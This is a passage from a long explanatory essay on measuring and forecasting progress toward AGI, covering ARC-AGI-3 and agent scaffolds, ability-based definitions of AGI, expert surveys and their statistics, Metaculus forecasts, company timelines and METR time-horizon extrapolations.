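Today's systems do best when a task has a precise goal and a quick way to check the answer. A computer can detect a win in a game or check a mathematical proof. A client who wants an attractive logo or a convincing voice-over can't supply such a test, so the agent has to judge its own work. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check what they had made, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several angles or playing through a game.

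The strongest AI systems also have trouble with ordinary office software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

ARC Prize considers invention another weakness. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Language models have proved famous conjectures, but mathematicians had already stated those problems exactly. It is harder to test whether a system can choose a worthwhile problem or notice that the usual way of describing one is wrong.

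### Measuring AGI by human abilities

Freelance projects and games each cover only part of what people can do. Two groups have tried to measure the whole range by dividing human intelligence into ten abilities and testing each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, draws its list from research in psychology and neuroscience.

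| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | General knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, speed | Perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, social cognition |
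| Human standard | A well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| Form of the result | One total, with 10% for each ability | Ten separate scores, each showing what share of people the system beats |
| Published scores | GPT-4 27%, GPT-5 57% | None for real systems |

Scores rose from 27% to 57% in a little over two years, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so today's best models would presumably score higher. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single total can obscure such a gap. A system with full marks for the other nine abilities would score 90%, even though it would remember nothing from one day to the next.

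Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the ten scores separate. They expect a serious weakness in any one faculty to stop a system from doing some things that most people can do. But they lack good tests. They found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the better tests are public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data.

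Both lists describe what a system must be able to do without specifying how it should work, so a single neural network could in principle score as well as a design with ten separate modules. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its software and tools, because developers often don't disclose which parts belong to the model. They acknowledge that if a system can search the web during a history test, the result no longer shows what the system remembers.

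### Inside a language-model agent

A language model has no access to the text of earlier requests unless the software around it, called a scaffold or harness, supplies that text again. The scaffold also lets the model use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme called CoALA that describes language agents, which combine a model with a scaffold, in terms borrowed from cognitive architectures such as Soar.

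| Part in CoALA | In a typical coding agent | Nearest part of Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The text currently in front of the model (its context) | Working memory |
| Episodic memory | Saved logs of earlier sessions | Episodic memory |
| Semantic memory | Saved notes and documents | Semantic memory |
| Procedural memory | The model's weights (the numbers set in training) and the scaffold's code | If-then rules |
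| Decision loop | The model chooses an action and the scaffold carries it out | Decision cycle |

Suppose an online shop starts charging some customers tax twice, and a manager asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold puts her request into the context, along with general instructions and a list of tools. It also searches the saved files and finds a note with the command that runs the shop's tests (semantic memory) and a log from last month showing that an earlier change to the code that handles tax broke refunds (episodic memory).

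The model considers whether to ask the manager which customers complained or search the code for every place that adds tax, and it picks the search. CoALA divides this decision into proposing, evaluating and selecting an action, although a model may do all three in one passage of text. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the context. They show that two functions both add tax to gift-wrapped orders.

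The model deletes one of the additions and runs the tests. The refund test fails, as seemed possible from the log. On the next pass through the loop, the model corrects the refund code and every test passes. It then saves a note, which a later session can retrieve, about the connection between gift wrapping, tax and refunds.

A Soar programmer might have written rules about tax or refunds, but nobody wrote any for this agent, because its knowledge of programming came from training. Soar learns by chunking, which produces rules that fire automatically, whereas the agent's note helps only if a later search finds it and the model uses it. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

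The agent loosely fits the definition of a cognitive architecture. It has a fixed arrangement of memories and a control loop, and the same parts can handle tax bugs, travel plans and legal research. But almost any program with storage and a loop would fit CoALA's categories, so fitting them doesn't by itself show that the arrangement contributes much to the agent's ability.

### Did learning at scale make designed architectures unnecessary?

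Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made the best-known case for this in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. General methods that can use more computing power, namely search and learning, eventually work better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, designers of cognitive architectures made the same mistake on a larger scale, by building in their understanding of the whole mind.

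The history of the ARC puzzles mostly supports him. In the two versions before ARC-AGI-3, the solver saw a few examples of a pattern and had to produce the next one. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this approach dominated for the next three years. In 2024, neural networks that trained further on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5%. On the harder second version, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

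Some researchers still use handwritten methods. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network, which scored 13.33% on that second version's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that had won in 2025, it scored 31.53%, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles. The handwritten program's advantage is its low cost, since leading language models score well over 90%.

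Using office software is another test. In 2023, Gidey and colleagues wrote that no software agent could yet use a computer as a person does, with a screen, keyboard and mouse, and proposed using cognitive architectures to make this possible. Three years later, language models can do much of this work.

Larger networks alone were not enough, though. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models trained only to predict more and more text still do badly on even the oldest puzzles. Progress came when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, since longer reasoning also uses more computing power. The evidence therefore supports him against people who would design a mind's parts by hand.

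### Have scaffolds rebuilt a cognitive architecture?

Another view is that the cognitive architecture has returned as the software around the model. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, because several groups ran it on the same 25 public games with the same weights.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Past reasoning kept and long records summarised | 38.3% |
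| Schema, a scaffold for building models of the games | 95.35% |

OpenAI obtained the second figure after noticing that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The setup also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a common setup without developers' own settings made comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since begun to publish both kinds of score.

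Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), goes further. It makes the model identify the objects in a game, write the game's rules as a program, test that program against past moves and use it to plan. This is close to a designed cognitive architecture, with separate steps for perception, modelling and planning. The score is somewhat inflated, because the team reran games that scored below 80% with more reasoning and kept the better result. Even so, most of the rise from 38% to 95% probably comes from the scaffold.

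But a handmade scaffold may not work on new problems. When the ARC Prize Foundation tried one on Claude Opus 4.6, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one game and stayed at 0% in another. Better models may also make much of the design unnecessary by creating, when needed, the parts that a human designer had to build into Schema. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 99.9% on harder games with only the memory features and none of Schema's prescribed steps. ARC Prize found that it wrote compact notes about objects, rules and plans on its own. When it could also run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs for combat and moving guards.

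The remaining gap between the two setups, 62.7% against 99.9%, shows that the score depends on both the model and its software, and that memory during a task matters a great deal. In the standard setup, more reasoning on each move made up for some of the missing memory, raising GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none". Those runs presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so a better record of the game was probably enough.

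The adapted setup mainly keeps text that the model has already read or written. It adds no planner or perception system, so the gap doesn't show that intelligence needs hand-designed modules. OpenAI also trains its models with their past reasoning available, so the standard setup removes something they have learned to rely on. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and could improve without a new brain design. The gap also doesn't measure memory over weeks or months, because each game starts fresh.

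The contest entries suggest that designers' choices still matter, especially when computing power is limited. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a freely available model on a single graphics processor, and credits many complementary choices in design and training rather than any one component. But most of these choices concern memory, speed and cost, and do not amount to a theory of how a mind works.

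### Does learning on the job still need a new architecture?

Goertzel thinks language models lack continual learning, and LeCun thinks they lack a model of the physical world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of pure neural networks, wants explicit symbolic models of the world. All three think more training of the same kind won't supply what is missing.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that the OpenAI system builds and uses symbolic world models. The notes that ARC Prize published do look like symbols and rules. But a trained model produced them, apparently without anyone designing a symbolic component, though OpenAI has not explained in detail how the system works. The result therefore supports his view that symbolic world models are useful, but gives less support to the view that designers have to build them in. It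 is weak evidence for or against LeCun's argument, because a grid of coloured cells is far simpler than a kitchen.

Marcus also questioned how robust this ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The contrast between GPT-6 Astra's scores on games and on freelance work fits that prediction. About two months later, Fable 5.2 scored much higher on the same freelance work, which suggests that further development of language models can reduce the problem.

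Lasting learning is the ability that current systems most plausibly lack. Burnell and colleagues point out that many of them learn only during training or from the text in front of them, and that a truly adaptable system should keep acquiring knowledge and skills and retain them. Agents can already learn a good deal within a task. Frieder's agents saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files they could return to after the original text had left the model's context, but the model's weights did not change during the games.

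Saved files may help an agent a lot in office work, where much of what a new employee learns is facts, such as who approves invoices and which customer hates phone calls. They seem less suitable for skills that are hard to put into words. A sound engineer learns to hear that a recording is slightly wrong, and reading a page of notes won't teach that. As notes accumulate, the agent also has to find the right one and recognise when it is out of date.

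The Remote Labor Index can't settle whether external memory is adequate, because each of its projects is self-contained. Researchers could test this better by giving an agent a hundred jobs for the same client over several months and comparing it with an identical agent whose files they erased after each job. The difference would show how much the files help, and human freelancers doing the same jobs would provide a benchmark for improvement. If the agent that kept its files improved far less than the freelancers, Goertzel would be right that external memory is inadequate. He would still have to show that a new architecture is needed, because a training method that let an ordinary neural network learn continually without forgetting would also solve the problem.

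## When do surveyed researchers and forecasters expect human-level AI?

In 2023, AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2047 when asked about tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations. In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts gave answers that imply a date of roughly 2057, and forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently given 2033. These people do disagree, but some of the spread comes from differences in definitions, question wording and methods of combining many answers into one date.

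### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They used an older, easier-to-meet definition of HLMI, a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

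| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

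People from the AGI conferences made up 42% of the respondents and gave the earliest 50% date. The most-cited authors, who had less reason to be enthusiastic about AGI, gave 2050. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a widely used list of 20 surveys, shows the overall dates in the row for the most-cited authors, apparently by mistake, which makes them look ten years more optimistic than they were.

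All these dates are medians. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, because respondents could choose years thousands of years away but none before 2012. If one respondent had switched from 2040 to 5000, the mean would have risen by about 18 years and the median would hardly have changed. Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers from their calculations. Including them would make little difference to the 50% date, for which only seven people ticked "never", but 28 did so for the 90% date. If those 28 answers were counted as later than any year, the median 90% date would be after 2075.

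Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could pick several of 17 options. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms drawn from neuroscience at 42.0% each, artificial neural networks at 39.6%, faster hardware at 37.3% and large datasets at 35.5%.

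Cognitive architectures were therefore a respectable choice among these respondents, though only about four more people chose them than chose neural networks. Enthusiasts from the AGI conferences don't seem to explain the result, since the four groups differed significantly on only one option, copying a whole human brain in software. Neural networks, hardware and data, the main ingredients of today's language models, were the next most popular options. But a person who ticked all three might not have expected anyone to succeed by combining them, and Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the exact options on the list.

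They also found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave, so those who favoured cognitive architectures did not expect HLMI noticeably sooner than the rest. Goertzel's and Arel's ten-year forecasts were therefore unusual even among people who favoured the same general approach.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The longest series of comparable results comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts since 2016. Her team invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences, most of whom do not work specifically on AGI. The HLMI dates below use the stricter definition, which covers every task. The last column gives the 50% date for full automation of labour, a very similar question that covers every occupation.

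| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI 10% | HLMI 50% | HLMI 90% | All occupations 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | – | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 | 2116 |

The 2016 survey gave a date for HLMI about 20 years later than Müller and Bostrom's. It used a much stricter definition and asked a different population, so the gap doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

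The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and new venues, so the wider sample is unlikely to explain the shift.

Respondents changed their minds much less about nearer events. In both years the survey included the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The expected dates for these tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 now had later dates than in 2016, even though the date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. Researchers might have come to expect slow progress followed by very rapid progress. More probably, few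 had a detailed picture of how the tasks related to HLMI, and a year of striking news changed their general impression of how far away HLMI was.

The low response rate is a smaller problem than it looks. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023, paid respondents and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Most of those who declined therefore never saw the questions, so the questions can't have put them off. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average and expected HLMI sooner, so the forecast date might have been slightly earlier if everyone had responded. The 15% who replied may still differ in other ways from those who didn't.

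A fourth survey followed in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the report in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again. If so, 2047, the figure people still usually quote, no longer reflects what researchers think. Even the newer answers predate all the AI systems that now lead the field.

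### Does the wording change the date?

In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for HLMI was much later when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years than when they gave years for fixed probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers, which show the gap before any statistical processing.

| Respondents who received | Median answers about HLMI |
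|---|---|
| Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Periods of 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

Respondents gave earlier forecasts when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. The median respondent asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance in that time and a 50% chance within 40 years. Forecasts about shop assistants differed in the same way. Among respondents asked for the probability by 2043, the median answer was 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year with a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

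Since AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question at random, the two groups should have held similar views. Nobody has established why their answers differ. All the median answers about HLMI are round numbers, which suggests that many respondents gave rough impressions, influenced by the version they saw. A researcher who answers "20 years" may not have a settled view on whether it will take 20 years or 40.

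The gap between tasks and occupations is larger and harder to defend. In each of the three surveys, the date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Different people answered the two questions (1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations in 2023), so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates.

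A difference in how the questions were asked could explain much of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and predict when that would happen. Someone who predicted 2120 for novelists, for example, could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. Respondents did not have to name the last task before answering about HLMI, and they expected most of the specific tasks elsewhere in the survey to be feasible within ten years.

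People may also interpret the survey's wording differently. "Task" can suggest something short and well defined, such as assembling a toy from instructions, whereas a surgeon or a manager has to decide what needs doing and take responsibility for it. Or the phrase "full automation of labour" may have made people think about when employers would replace their staff, although the survey instructions were to consider only feasibility. AI Impacts could separate these explanations by asking some people to estimate when AI could do the hardest task they can think of before they answer about HLMI. If their HLMI dates moved close to 2116, the order of the questions would be the main cause of the gap.

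Grace and colleagues produced a third estimate by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then projecting the same pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24-year estimate for HLMI and far from the 93-year estimate for all occupations. This gives only limited support to the earlier date, because the projections are for individual areas and HLMI can't be reached until the slowest area reaches human level. The method can also give very different answers. When the economist Robin Hanson informally put a similar question to about ten experts, most reported progress of 10% or less in 20 years, a pace at which reaching human level would take about two centuries.

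### How do thousands of answers become one date?

Each respondent gave only three estimates, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's estimates, producing a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100% and gives a probability for every year. They then took the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reached 50%.

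A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all of a respondent's three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that match all three points and found that they barely changed the combined result.

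The averaging step matters more. These three invented respondents show why.

| | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Second respondent | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Third respondent | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 32% | 43% | 77% |
| Median | 5% | 20% | 80% |

If the probabilities rise evenly between the years in the table, the mean reaches 50% in 2068 and the median in 2080. The first respondent's confidence raises the mean in the early years but doesn't affect the median. The third respondent's doubts lower the mean in the later years. The real data follow the same pattern, so the mean gives early 10% dates and 90% dates centuries away.

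Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data with the median and merged the questions about tasks and occupations into a single forecast.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His calculation for occupations gives 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the published paper.)

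So the same survey can yield a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that merging the two questions is an improvement, but very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The date of 2843 deserves no weight as a prediction. The fixed years given to respondents went no further than 50 years ahead, so most of the curve beyond that comes from the mathematics rather than from their answers.

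He prefers to give a range rather than a single year, and his figures for disagreement support this. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Surveying a thousand more people would make the average more precise but would not reduce this disagreement.

### The expert panel's forecast in 2026

Much more recent opinions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

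The experts gave their dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the probability for each date by 0.8 gives the overall chance of AGI by then.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% in the middle column, which is halfway between 50% and 75%. The date should therefore be about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or roughly 2057. News reports that experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050 give a date about seven years too early.

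The 2057 figure is approximate. It relies on the probability rising steadily between 2050 and 2065, though it may rise faster in the first few years. It also relies on multiplying medians from two separate questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other. If the experts who doubt that AGI will arrive at all also tend to expect it late, the true median could differ from 2057 by several years.

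Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. They have excellent records on other subjects, but in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that they had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts had.

The panel has not repeated the AGI question, but its experts and superforecasters have raised their predictions of how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists made these predictions in summer 2025 and again in the eighth wave, using the Technological Richter Scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89,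 according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while the public's average barely changed.

The public also expects slower progress on a more concrete measure, AI's ability to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Experts thought AI would probably reach this level by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028, but the public's median was 2037. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which AI Impacts includes in its list, however, non-experts expected human-level AI sooner than AI experts did, giving it a 50% chance by 2039 rather than 2061.

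### What exactly are the panelists predicting?

For the institute's AGI question, panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will vote that AGI exists. The vote gives the institute a way to settle the question, since no instrument can measure whether a system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job. But the date then depends on the panel's judgment as well as the technology. If a company releases a qualifying system in 2035 and the panel takes three years to be convinced, because nobody has tested it on tax law or air-traffic control, the correct forecast would be 2038. The panel could also agree too early, after an impressive product launch.

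The description of AGI also varies somewhat. A footnote to the institute's post summarises the standard as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional.

Critics have focused on an earlier question, from the panel's first wave in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match for actual progress. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic objected that this was a lot of progress for the slowest option, and that people who expected less had no option that matched their view. The label "slow" might also influence what panelists considered normal.

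A member of the institute's team replied that "best match" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, so someone who expected very little progress could still choose the slow scenario. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. He also argued that a list of scenarios covering every possibility would be too long to answer, and that the panel's other questions fill the gaps. This is a reasonable defence, but the answers are still little help in estimating how many experts expect almost no progress.

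The second criticism led to a correction. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The experts had instead predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. As in an election, a share of votes is different from a chance of winning. A forecaster who is certain that the panel will split 60 to 40 in favour of the rapid scenario might answer 60%. So might one who thinks there is a 60% chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone chooses it, and a 40% chance that no one will. Only the first is certain that the rapid scenario will win.

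The institute's team member at first defended the use of probabilities, saying that asking people to predict a group's judgment is an established method and makes it possible to reward accuracy. But in December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The AGI question from the eighth wave avoids this mistake. Respondents gave the probability of a definite event, a majority vote, so the 80% is a real probability.

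### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers post and revise probabilities for future events. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of AI forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in February 2026 about 2,000 Metaculus forecasters together gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The scorecard wrongly gives 2040 as the date from the 2023 researcher survey, so its other figures may also be wrong. But the 2033 date fits the review by Sarma and colleagues, who place the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s.

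The site has a weak and a strong AGI question, and the 2033 date appears to belong to the strong one. The strong question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and score highly on tests of general knowledge and programming. Unlike the expert panel's definition, it includes some physical skill. But it sets no limit on cost and doesn't require the system to do anyone's job, so a system could qualify years before it met either the panel's definition or the HLMI standard.

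The easier target explains part of the gap between 2033 and the panel's 2057, but probably not all of it. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to answer this one. Metaculus forecasters can also update their forecasts within hours of news, whereas the 2023 survey records what researchers thought in October of that year.

Metaculus's February date and the panel's May answers predate the rapid progress later in 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human research team working without AI. In August, the member of the group who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

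## What dates do leading AI developers give, and how are dates derived from trends?

Leading AI developers mostly give dates between 2027 and 2030, but for different milestones, from an automated AI researcher to a Nobel-level discovery. Independent forecasters often reach similar years by extending a trend, usually the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. The arithmetic is simple, but reasonable choices of inputs can give dates as different as 2027 and 2031.

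### The companies' dates

The dates in the table come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026).

| Who | When they said it | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years, so by about 2030 |
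| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded to a survey | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030 |

OpenAI's date is a target, and a company can set a target without expecting to meet it. OpenAI said in September, however, that it had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". The 91% is a share of employees, so one who thinks the discovery 60% likely counts the same as one who is certain. Only 39% of US adults expected such a discovery by 2030, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. A Nobel-level discovery is also a much easier milestone than AGI. AI has already proved famous conjectures in mathematics, and a system could make a comparable discovery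 in chemistry but still be unable to do a small company's accounts.

Anthropic's date is the first that anyone will be able to check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis whose author gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted a more exact definition and some intermediate predictions. The author also thought powerful AI by early 2027 was unlikely. Early 2027 is now only weeks away, and the best public model still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the doubt looks reasonable. However, Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic about the last 18 months.

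### How METR measures a time horizon

Most forecasts based on trends use the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model itself may finish a task of that length much faster than a person.

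The curve has two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon *h* and a slope *b*. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, its chance of success is 80% on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task. Its horizon is therefore 12 hours or three hours, depending on how much reliability the user wants. Its 99% horizon would be about seven minutes. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

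A model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves only on the hardest tasks, because one slope has to fit the whole curve. METR (2026) acknowledged this in a note on the measure's limits.

### From a trend to a date

In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. For AI to reliably do a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, the horizon has to grow about 52-fold, which is about 5.7 doublings. That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, which gives March 2028, or 40 months if it doubles every seven, which gives August 2029.

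Both rates have some support. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days (6.5 months) over the whole record and about 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. In November the group published a new version, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a task set with longer and more open-ended work. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

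Faisal doesn't give the success rate for that week. If it is METR's usual 50%, a month-long task is only two doublings away, and AI would reach it in about seven months, around June 2027. Most of the difference between June 2027 and March 2028 would then come from using a 50% success rate instead of 80%.

A month of work is also an arbitrary target, since nobody knows what horizon corresponds to replacing a programmer, let alone to AGI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Growing from 3.1 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings. The horizon would reach that length in mid-2029 at four months per doubling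 and in autumn 2031 at seven.

### Messy tasks, few tasks and a changing rate

A time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks at the time. It estimates that the horizon on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The horizons on the easily checked tasks and the randomly picked ones therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings.

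Work that needs judgment can be even harder for models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but they can't easily train it this way to choose a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good.

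Another problem is that METR has had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier critique, counted only 14 in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of these were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which companies train their models on for commercial reasons. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

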